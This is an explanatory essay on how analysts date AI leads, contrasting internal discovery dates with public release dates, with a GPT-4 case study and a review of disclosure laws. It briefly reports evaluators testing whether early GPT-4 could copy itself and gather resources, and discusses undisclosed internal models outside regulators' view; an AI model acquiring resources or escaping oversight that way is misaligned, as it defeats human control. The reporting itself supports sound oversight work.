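# Internal discovery dates versus public release dates in judging AI lead lengths

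## The dates that mark a lead and how holding time distorts it

A lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the time by which one developer reaches a technique or level of capability before another. Analysts usually state it in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. People use such numbers to argue about how fast rivals catch up and whether a single project could pull too far ahead to be caught.

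Almost all of these numbers are measured from release dates, the days on which people outside a company could first use its models, but the company had each model earlier. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a safety document published with the model. It released GPT-4 about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, as Guzman reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (2023).

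Suppose a rival had released an equally good model in March 2024, a year behind by release date. If it finished the model only days before release, the two models were finished 19 months apart. If it finished in March 2023 and held the model for a year, they were finished seven months apart. The release dates are the same in both cases, so a one-year lead by release date leaves a year of uncertainty about when the rival first had a model that good.

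### Eight events that someone could date

Several events mark a technique's progress from a researcher's idea to public knowledge, and any of them could be used to date the start or end of a lead. They usually happen in this order.

| Event | What happens | Who can usually date it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Someone proposes the technique | Often nobody |
| First convincing result | An experiment persuades the developer's researchers that the technique works | The research team |
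| Finished training run | A model with the capability exists | The developer |
| Internal deployment | Staff start to use the model in their work | The developer |
| Limited outside access | Chosen testers, customers or partners get the model | The developer and the people it chose |
| Announcement | The developer tells the public that the model or result exists | Everyone |
| Release | Outsiders can use the model | Everyone |
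| Published method | A paper explains the technique well enough for others to copy it | Everyone |

The first convincing result is a better starting point for measuring a lead than the idea behind it. Many ideas circulate for years before anybody gets them to work, and several companies can have the same one at once. A convincing result gives a company a reason to move people and computing power to the technique, and it can come long before the public hears anything. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders count ten months of secrecy before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to work through a long chain of thought before it answers.

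The end of a training run is an imprecise date because developers may keep changing the model afterward. OpenAI's system card distinguishes an early version of GPT-4, which the company had fine-tuned to follow instructions, from the launch version, which it had made safer and more helpful and tested in-house on 10 March 2023, four days before release. The August date is therefore a fair one for GPT-4's underlying ability but a poor one for the finished product, since the model was rougher then than the one customers got.

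Internal deployment can also begin before a model is in its final form. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting security holes, on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. The test results Anthropic later published come from the final snapshot, a later saved version of the model.

Definitions of internal deployment differ. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately drop the word "exclusively" and count any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Their definition suits regulators,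 who care what a model is used for, but it doesn't suit a measurement of leads, because internal deployment then continues after release and marks no period of secrecy. This section therefore uses the narrower sense, in which a developer's own staff use a model while outsiders lack access.

Limited outside access causes more trouble than any other event in the table. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, the month training ended, and eventually engaged more than 50. If those testers count as outsiders, OpenAI did not hold GPT-4 back at all. In late March 2026 a leak revealed that early-access customers were already testing Anthropic's unannounced Mythos Preview, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced access for a group of partner organisations, for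 defensive security work only, and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview therefore has three dates within six weeks of its first internal use, none of which is a general release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen has collected the periods for which outside evaluators had access to other models before release, but warns that the collection may not be representative because many developers never disclosed one.

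A developer can announce a model months before releasing it. OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI records the two dates in separate columns of its model data. Sometimes a developer announces a result without releasing the model that produced it. Anthropic credited a new lower bound in the mathematics of the Riemann zeta function to an "unreleased research version of Claude". Rivals learned that day that a language model could produce such a result, but they could not use the model.

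A release date may apply to only some of a model's capabilities. Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, does not have those safeguards. Fable 5's release date is therefore the public release date for the model's ordinary programming skill, but not for the skills the safeguards block.

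The first company to publish a method may not be the first to discover it. Buck and Anders write that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data, before DeepMind published them. Dating that discovery from the paper would therefore give the wrong month and the wrong company.

### Why analysts count from releases anyway

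Release dates are useful for measuring leads because they are public, mean roughly the same thing at every company, and mark the first day on which outsiders can run tests. Epoch AI bases its gap estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and a model needs enough public results to get a score. To measure how far open-weight models (models that anyone can download) trail closed ones, Epoch AI takes the best open model available on each day and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. This calculation needs hundreds of dates, and Epoch AI can use release dates because they "are observed without uncertainty".

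Dates from inside companies are harder to establish than public release dates. Charnock and colleagues point out that developers have no standard procedure for reporting on the models they use internally. Outsiders rely on system cards, leaks, interviews and occasional remarks by executives, which tend to give the dates of different events.

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap between closed and open models, because leading labs do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The size of this effect depends partly on how long companies hold models back, and observers disagree about that. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as each spending months inside the company before release. Buck and Anders think that competition now pushes companies to release models fairly soon after training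 and testing. Neither view would settle how much the measured lead is distorted, even if it were exactly right, because a delay that every company shares does not change the lead.

### The terms, and the identity that links them

The discovery date is the day a developer first has either a convincing internal result for a technique or a trained model with the relevant capability. These are different events, so each use of the term has to specify which one it means. The release date is the day outsiders can first use the model. Access for selected testers or partners does not count as release here, and neither does an announcement or a paper without access. Each of these has its own name. The holding time is the period between a developer's discovery date and its release date.

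The leader is the developer that made the discovery first, and the follower is the one that made it later, regardless of which released first. The release gap is the follower's release date minus the leader's release date. The internal gap is the follower's discovery date minus the leader's discovery date.

Analysts can see the release gap, and mostly want the internal gap. Each developer's discovery date equals its release date minus its holding time. Subtracting the leader's discovery date from the follower's therefore gives

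internal gap = release gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

This accounting does not depend on any theory of how companies behave, and it holds for any two developers as long as all four dates concern the same technique or capability.

The error in a lead measured from releases is the difference between the two companies' holding times. If both hold their models for the same length of time, whether two days or two years, the release gap equals the internal gap. The release gap is too small if the leader holds longer and too large if the follower does. Evidence that AI companies keep models secret for months is therefore not by itself evidence that published leads are too short.

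Two invented cases show how far off a release gap can be, in both directions. All figures are in months.

| | Example (a) | Example (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader discovers | 0 | 0 |
| Leader releases | 9 | 1 |
| Follower discovers | 6 | 4 |
| Follower releases | 11 | 16 |
| Leader's holding time | 9 | 1 |
| Follower's holding time | 5 | 12 |
| Release gap | 2 | 15 |
| Internal gap | 2 + 9 − 5 = 6 | 15 + 1 − 12 = 4 |

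The follower was further behind in example (a) than in example (b), but someone with only the release dates would see a small lead in (a) and a large one in (b). The follower in (b) made the discovery four months after the leader, then spent a year testing it, making it cheap enough to sell, or deciding whether to sell it at all. Holding time can even reverse the order of release. If the leader in (a) had waited until month 12, the follower would have released first and outsiders would have named the wrong company as the leader, because the release gap would have been minus one month while the internal gap was still six.

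The examples also differ in what they show about how quickly a technique spreads. In (a) the follower made its discovery in month 6, three months before the leader released anything. Barring leaks, it found the technique without knowing that anyone else had made it work. This case is evidence about the rediscovery interval, the time a rival needs to find a technique without being told that it works. In (b) the leader released in month 1 and the follower had its result in month 4. Those three months are a reaction time, the time from a public release or announcement to a rival's matching result. The internal gap in (b) is four months, the leader's one-month holding time plus the three-month reaction time, so it does not measure the speed of independent discovery.

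The identity is easy to misuse by comparing dates for different milestones. Suppose the follower in example (a) got its first convincing result in month 6 and finished a full model only in month 9. An analyst who knows the leader's first result from an interview and the follower's finished model from a system card would put the internal gap at nine months. Three of those months are the follower's training time, which a like-for-like comparison would exclude. Such mismatches are hard to avoid when every company discloses something different.

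### Carrying a range

Outsiders seldom know the exact day of a discovery. OpenAI gave only the month in which GPT-4's training ended, so the holding time is between 195 days (from 31 August) and 225 days (from 1 August). That range is consistent with both the six months that Stix and colleagues give and the seven in Buck and Anders' post.

Uncertainty about holding times makes the internal gap uncertain too. The smallest internal gap that fits the evidence is the release gap plus the leader's shortest possible holding time minus the follower's longest. The largest is the release gap plus the leader's longest possible holding time minus the follower's shortest. In example (a), suppose outsiders could establish only that the leader held its model for seven to ten months and the follower for three to six. The internal gap then lies between 2 + 7 − 6 = 3 months and 2 + 10 − 3 = 9 months. The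 range for each holding time is three months wide, and the range for the internal gap is six months wide because the widths add up. The release gap of two months, given with no stated uncertainty, looks more precise than "three to nine" but falls outside that range.

Often the evidence covers only one company. If the leader's holding time is known and the follower's is not, the internal gap can be no larger than the release gap plus the leader's holding time, because the follower's holding time cannot be negative. For GPT-4, this means the internal gap to any later rival exceeds the release gap by at most about seven months, and by that much only if the rival released its model on the day it was ready. There is no similar lower limit, because the follower may have held its own model for a month or a year, and the longer it did, the smaller the real lead was. A well-documented delay at the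 leader is therefore a reason to raise the upper end of an estimate, but people tend to add it to the central estimate.

The range from this procedure is also a worst case. Its upper end assumes that the leader's holding time was as long as the evidence allows and the follower's was as short as it allows. If the same pressures act on both, the two holding times will tend to rise and fall together, and much of the uncertainty cancels. Competition is one such pressure, and Buck and Anders doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months.

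They also describe how the symmetry could break. A company confident that it is well ahead, for instance because its models are speeding up its own research, has less reason to hurry a release. Stix and colleagues give two further reasons for such a company to keep its best system to itself. The system may be worth more as a substitute for scarce AI researchers than as a product, and a public release would let competitors use it too. If the leader holds its models longer while followers keep releasing promptly to win customers, the release gap will shrink, or fail to grow, as the internal gap widens. This is an argument about incentives, and a company that sells access to models also has a strong incentive to release, because it needs better models to sell.

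### Models that never come out

A holding time ends at public release, and some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it calls only Model 2. Staff use it heavily for coding and other work, and the company does not intend to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The disclosure came in a risk report, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on that document, notes that it covers events up to 15 July. Model 2 therefore existed by 15 July, and outsiders still lacked it when Axios wrote on 14 August, so its holding time by then was at least a month. It could have been longer, because the model may have been finished well before 15 July, and these dates set no upper limit.

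Leaving unreleased models out of an average holding time makes companies look quicker to release than they are. Statisticians call this problem censoring. It also occurs in medical trials, where leaving out patients who are still alive when the study closes would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Suppose a developer held three released models for two, three and four months, and has held a fourth, still unreleased, for 12 months so far. The average over released models is three months. Including the fourth model raises it to at least 5.25 months, and that minimum rises every month the model stays unreleased. Any table of holding times that an outsider compiles from release announcements has this bias.

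If the leader never releases, the identity can't be used, because there is no release gap to correct. The internal gap still has an upper limit. The follower must have made its discovery by the day it released, so the internal gap is at most the follower's release date minus the leader's discovery date. If the follower is the one that never releases, the error runs in the opposite direction. The public record shows its deficit growing by a day every day, even though it may have caught up long ago.

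How much holding time distorts a lead depends on whether it is measured for a model or for a capability. An unreleased model conceals a lead only if it can do something that the company's released models cannot, and a capability's holding time ends when any of the company's models brings it to the public. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, and most of these presumably conceal no lead. The same risk report mentions a Model 1, which thezvi describes as broadly similar to two models Anthropic had already disclosed, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Mythos Preview never reached general users under that name, but much of what it could do may have reached them through Fable 5, with the security skills held back.

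*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay on the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access, distinguishes models that are never released from models that are released late, and treats the first as the more serious problem. That ranking seems right for measuring leads, because people can correct the error from a late release once the dates emerge, whereas a model that is never released may leave no dates at all.

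### Months and amounts of progress

Even when measured correctly, the same internal gap in months can represent different amounts of progress. Epoch AI found that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The six-month internal gap in example (a) equals 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart, differ by about 8 points.

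Most of the acceleration in AI progress must be real, because shrinking holding times could explain only part of it. If companies release sooner and sooner after discovery, releases bunch up and progress looks faster than it was. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024. For shrinking holding times alone to make two years of releases look 90% faster, they would have had to fall by almost 22 months over those two years. A drop from GPT-4's seven months to zero would account for an apparent speed-up of about 29%.

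The problem grows if AI systems start to speed up AI research. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with a forecasting model's projections of how many times faster AI makes software research. For June 2028, the best internal system is projected to multiply research speed by 2.8, and a system three months older by about 2. The figures are 84 and 9 for February 2029, and 1,700 and 84 for May 2029. The advantage from the same three-month delay thus grows from a factor of 1.4 to about 20. The forecasting model is speculative, and according to the essay, its projections probably overstate the gap for people whose work is not software research. The direction of the trend doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. Buck and Anders make the same point without figures when they warn that a couple of months is "not a constant-sized yardstick".

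Converting progress into months also depends on the test. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which thezvi converts to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. thezvi guesses that a month is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic left out general skills that Model 2 did not need for its purpose. Anthropic describes Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller one than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That jump was worth several ordinary releases, and thezvi presumes from the comparison that Model 2 is multiple releases ahead for internal purposes. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since Model 2 fell short of that jump. Mythos 5 also scored below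 its predecessor on the research test, so the test is either noisy or sensitive to something other than overall progress. One month is probably too low a figure for the research lead that Model 2 gives Anthropic, but there is no agreed rate for converting the research score into months.

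## How outsiders date work done inside a company

Most of the evidence outsiders have about discovery dates only limits when a discovery could have happened. It shows that a model existed by a certain day, or that its training cannot have ended before a certain day.

### System cards and risk reports

A developer knows when its own training runs ended, so its system cards should be the best source. GPT-4's card is unusually helpful because it gives the month training ended. Later cards tend to confirm internal use without dating it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, quotes several of them. Anthropic wrote that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally before deploying it", and OpenAI mentioned internal use of a "pre-final version" of GPT-5.5, but neither statement gives a start date.

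Anthropic said it gave staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on", so staff had a working model before training ended. An analyst who used the last day of training as the discovery date would therefore date the discovery too late, and no other single day is an obvious replacement. The error is larger for a technique, because the experiment that first persuaded researchers may predate the model by many months.

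Companies also choose which delays to mention. They have more reason to disclose a long wait before release, which can show careful testing, than a short one, which can make the release look rushed. The holding times that can be worked out from system cards are therefore probably longer than average.

A risk report can reveal a model that has no system card, as Anthropic's did with Model 2, but it establishes only the latest date the model could have been completed.

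### The dates on which testers received a model

If an outside tester received a model four weeks before its release, the developer had it for at least four weeks before releasing it. miclchen compiled testing periods with help from Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked the results. The compilation has enough detail to calculate this minimum for several models.

| Model | First dated access by an outside tester | Release | Minimum holding time |
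|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR, 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 15 days |
| o1-preview | METR, 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | METR, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
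| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |

METR and Apollo Research are independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body.

These minimums can be far below the real figure. METR got o1-preview nine days before release, so OpenAI must have had the model for at least that long. Buck and Anders count ten months of secrecy before o1, but that includes earlier work on the technique behind the model.

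The length of a testing window depends mainly on how much notice the developer gives. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice". Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long. Short windows like these are evidence that the test was rushed, not that the model was new. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and of the six models in the table, only GPT-5 reached a tester that early. If every developer followed the recommendation, the documented minimums would rise to about four weeks even if developers held models no longer than before.

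A tester's date can also be too early for the finished product. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's testers snapshots from different stages of training, starting in early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch on 13 May. The March snapshots may have lacked abilities the launched model had, so the minimum holds only for abilities already present in the version the testers received.

### Training-data cutoffs

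A model's training-data cutoff is the date of the most recent material it was trained on. Training cannot end before that date, so the developer cannot have had the finished model for longer than the time between the cutoff and the release.

For example, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives Opus 4.6's cutoff as August 2025. The final training run therefore ended no earlier than 1 August, so Anthropic had the finished model for at most 188 days before releasing it on 5 February 2026. Apollo's access puts the minimum at 12 days. The true figure is probably well below the maximum, because preparing the data and running the training took up part of that time.

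Developers do not always declare a model's cutoff, and what a model says about its own cutoff is unreliable. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured cutoffs by testing what models know about the news. They used a language model to turn about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 into some 8,400 candidate questions. They checked these by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could have predicted before the event, such as the date of an actor's death. The final set has about seven questions for each week of the period.

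Another run of the same language model scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores closely matched those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83 out of a maximum of 1). The team ordered the scores by event date and applied a changepoint algorithm, which finds the dates when the average score shifts abruptly. They also counted refusals, because a developer may train a model to decline questions about events after its official cutoff even if its training data includes some information about them.

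The method worked well for xAI's Grok-4. The average score stayed near 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell, while refusals climbed from 6.5% to 77%. xAI had declared a cutoff of November 2024, but the model's self-reported cutoff was November 2023, a year too early. The benchmark is most useful when a developer hasn't declared a cutoff. For example, it estimates a cutoff of July 2024 for both DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Mistral Medium 3.

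Other results were less clear. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, a modest one in February 2023 and a severe one in December 2024, a month before the cutoff Anthropic declared. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and later added a more limited set. For OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, they detected a cutoff of September 2023, although OpenAI declared July 2024. The model was released in August 2025, so its holding time could be up to 23 months based on the detected cutoff, or up to 13 months based on the declared one.

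The declared date is better for this purpose if the developer is telling the truth. Even a small amount of data from July 2024 proves that training was still going on then, but it may be too little to improve the model's answers about that month's news. The benchmark estimates the earliest probable cutoff, so a maximum holding time based on it tends to be too long.

Reusing an old base model loosens the limit further. A developer can train an old base model for months more on data that contains no recent news, then release it with the old cutoff. Anthropic gives the same cutoff, January 2026, for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If a developer releases three models with the same cutoff several months apart, the longest possible holding time grows with each release, even if the developer finished each model only a week before releasing it.

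Adding fresh data late in training can make a capability look newer than it is. Suppose a developer has a model with a new ability in March, trains it further on data up to the end of June, and releases it at the end of August. The data cutoff shows that the final training run ended at most two months before release, but the ability is at least five months old by then. A cutoff therefore limits how long the developer could have held the final model, but not how old its techniques or capabilities could be.

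### Leaks, interviews and court records

Press leaks can give dates that are too late or too early, depending on what leaked. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for about a month when the model's existence leaked, so a date based on the leak would be late by at least that much.

A leaked codename usually makes a discovery look earlier than it was. It shows that a project existed, but a company can name a project, staff it and talk about it for a year before it produces anything convincing. Treating the first mention of a codename as the discovery date counts that year as part of the lead.

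Interviews with staff also tend to produce early dates. People remember the first promising experiment behind a successful technique and forget others that seemed equally promising but led nowhere. They and their employers also get credit for being first. Buck and Anders' remark about the Chinchilla scaling laws changes the account of who was ahead, but showing how long the lead was would require a dated document from inside Anthropic or OpenAI.

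Court records may include emails and memos dated when they were written, so outsiders don't have to rely on anyone's memory. But the parties choose these documents to prove points about contracts or ownership, and an email announcing a breakthrough proves only that its writer believed there had been one.

### A bend in the capability curve

An important technique should eventually raise a developer's benchmark scores. If a company's models improve at a steady rate for two years and then start to improve faster, something in its methods or resources changed, and the date of the acceleration indicates when the change took effect at scale. One argument about how soon Anthropic matched OpenAI's reasoning work relies on such an acceleration.

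A bend in the curve of a developer's model scores usually comes well after the first convincing result for the technique behind it. The developer first has to build the technique into a large model, and outsiders can score that model only once they have access to it, so the curve already includes the time the company kept the technique internal. A developer can also produce a bend without a new technique if it starts spending much more on computing power.

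The fitted date is imprecise too. Epoch AI's estimate for the acceleration across all developers is April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, that estimate is too early, because a model that outsiders could not yet test could not have raised public scores. A single company releases far fewer models than the whole industry, so an acceleration in its progress is even harder to date.

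### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have written rules that touch on internal models, but the two state laws do not require a developer to report when it finished a model or when its staff began to use it.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that deploys a new model must publish a transparency report, and the only date the report must include is the release date. That date may not match general release, because the law counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to METR for testing would not require a report, but giving it to chosen partners for their own work apparently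 would.

Every three months, or on another schedule it sets, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through records requests. An earlier version of SB 53, the bill that created this requirement, would have made the assessments public. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the removal of that provision among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

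A series of quarterly summaries might let an official date the start of a model's internal use to within three months, but only if the company assessed the model promptly and identified it, and the law requires neither. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that officials receive the summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently check them. They also point out that developers must describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but that the law never defines the word. If it did, every company would be dating the same event.

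Enforcement is another weak point. According to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the AI policy group ARI, it will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. If that is right, the state will learn about undisclosed internal models much as everyone else does.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The public report it requires, described in the New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026), again includes the release date but no earlier date. Under the Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026), the confidential quarterly summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services,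 which may share them with other government bodies but not with the public.

New York also requires large developers to register, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. The form, described in the New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Officials can use it to find people to question about internal models, but it doesn't list the models themselves.

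It is unsettled whether the EU's AI Act covers internal models, and Pistillo sets out both sides. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. One of its recitals also treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service. But the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a system enters service. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not count as scientific research. Their reading seems more natural for a model that staff use every day to build products.

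*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's voluntary code accompanying the Act, goes further than the American laws in some respects. Its documentation form has separate fields for the date of a model's first release and the date of its release in the EU. A developer completes the form when it places a model on the market, and the EU's AI Office sees it on request and in confidence.

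Unlike any state law, the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to estimate when they expect to have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. They must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the document containing those estimates. The chapter also refers to the notice that developers must send the Commission once a model meets the AI Act's test for systemic risk, which could be a dated record of a model still in training. The estimates and the notice would both help to measure leads, but neither has to be public. For models that never reach the market, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mostly the high-level document containing the estimates, because detailed reports on individual models are due only at market release.

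### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues have made the most detailed proposal for what developers should reveal about internal models. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of such models changes significantly. It would cover which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, how they score on a few public benchmarks, and how much their abilities differ from those of released models. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details.

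They also considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority than questions about tasks, autonomy and monitoring. That is reasonable for people worried about accidents, but it leaves out the most useful figure for measuring leads. Regular benchmark scores would partly make up for the omission. If a capability was missing from one report and present in the next, outsiders would know its discovery date to within 90 days. If two companies reported on that schedule, the range for the gap between their internal discovery dates would be up to 180 days wide. That is too wide to settle a dispute about a three-month lead but narrow enough to settle one about a year-long lead.

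Developers object to disclosing information about internal models mainly because it could reveal secrets. A disclosure could alert competitors to a new training run well before release or show how a company divides its computing power. It could also push rivals to speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can report in broad terms, send sensitive details only to regulators or to evaluators under confidentiality agreements, and publish some facts after a short delay.

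The objection is serious for dates, because news that a technique works is valuable to a rival that is still unsure whether to try it. Delaying disclosure is a good answer, because a discovery date is just as useful for measuring a past lead a year later, when rivals have little left to gain from learning it.

The other objection is cost. Running difficult benchmarks on internal models takes computing power and care, and companies would need to make an inventory of their models before they could report on them. Charnock and colleagues did not estimate these costs, but they expect most of them to come at the start, since companies already prepare quarterly summaries for California and could reuse the material. Adding a date to a report would take almost no extra work, because the company's training logs already contain it.

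Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, makes the more modest suggestion that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. This would let more officials see the reports, but not the researchers who measure leads.

Outsiders could not easily check any of these reports, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. They point to a 2026 METR assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If METR repeated the assessment at regular intervals with the same tests, it would have comparable dates by which each of the four developers had a given capability.

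## GPT-4 and other language models held back from 2020 to 2024

OpenAI had GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and has described much of what its staff did in that time. Those details matter for dating the lead because the model changed somewhat before release.

### From the August model to the March one

OpenAI wrote in GPT-4's system card that it had been working on the model and its launch plan since early August. Training therefore probably ended near the start of the month, which means OpenAI held the model for closer to 225 days than 195. This is only weak evidence, because OpenAI also ran safety tests on checkpoints, versions of the model saved partway through training, so the work it described may have begun before training ended.

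The experts OpenAI recruited that month tried to make the model misbehave in fields ranging from chemistry to law. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model and choose which automatic tests to build. It also taught the model to refuse certain requests and built programs called classifiers to flag text that broke its rules. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective at doing so.

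OpenAI says it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4 partly because it worried that the model would make rivals hurry and cut corners on safety. It recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect the race between AI developers. They expected that waiting a further six months would slow the race down. OpenAI does not say whether it delayed the launch at all because of this advice.

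The released model was better than the August one in ways that users would notice. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4* (2023), lists feedback from ChatGPT users among the material that improved the model. ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022, so that part of the training must have happened at least three months after August. The final version also had a longer context, meaning it could take in more text at once, and it solved some problems that the versions ARC tested could not.

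The August model probably already had GPT-4's knowledge, though. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, which had only been through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model also scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The best outside model tested in a similar way had scored 70.7%, and the best of any kind, including models tuned for a particular benchmark, had scored 75.2%. It seems likely that the base model in these tests is the one that finished training in August. If so, OpenAI had a model in August that scored about 11 points higher than the best rival result it could cite the following March.

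GPT-4's discovery date therefore depends on the capability. It is August 2022 for knowledge and exam questions, and between December 2022 and the launch for the assistant that people used, so OpenAI held the assistant back for at most about three and a half months.

The calculations below use August as the date for the trained model, though one could argue for an earlier date because people planning OpenAI's next steps had good evidence about GPT-4 before training ended. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by extrapolating from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Before training ended, it also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on most problems in a programming benchmark. But OpenAI wrote that some capabilities remained hard to predict, so August is still the better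 date.

### The first rivals to match GPT-4

The length of OpenAI's lead depends on which rival ended it. The main candidates are Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

Google announced Gemini in December 2023 in three sizes, Nano, Pro and Ultra. Its paper on the family, *Gemini* (2023), compared Ultra with other companies' models. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), which tested Gemini Pro that month, described Google's reported results as the first to rival OpenAI's GPT models across a wide variety of tasks. It said only that Ultra "reportedly" beat GPT-4, since the figures were Google's own. Google opened Ultra to the public in February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4's release.

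OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months, and adding these to the release gap gives an internal gap of at most 18 months. The December paper lowers that limit to about 16 months, because Google must have had Ultra by then to test it. The paper sets no lower limit, and the internal gap could even have been shorter than the release gap if Google finished Ultra well before December.

For Claude 3 Opus it is possible to work out both ends of the range. Anthropic released it on 4 March 2024, so the release gap is just under 12 months. Its training data ran to August 2023, so Anthropic held it for between zero and about seven months. The smallest and largest internal gaps are then, in months:

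12 + 7 − 7 = 12

12 + 7 − 0 = 19

These figures assume that GPT-4 finished training in early August 2022. If it finished on August 31, the lower figure could be 11.

For the gap to be 12 months, Anthropic would have had to finish training as soon as it gathered its last data, and for it to be 19, Anthropic would have had to release the model on the day training ended. Neither is realistic. Allowing a month for the rest of the training and a month for testing narrows the range to 13 to 18 months. Both allowances are guesses, but any reasonable allowance for the remaining training makes the gap longer than the 12 months between releases.

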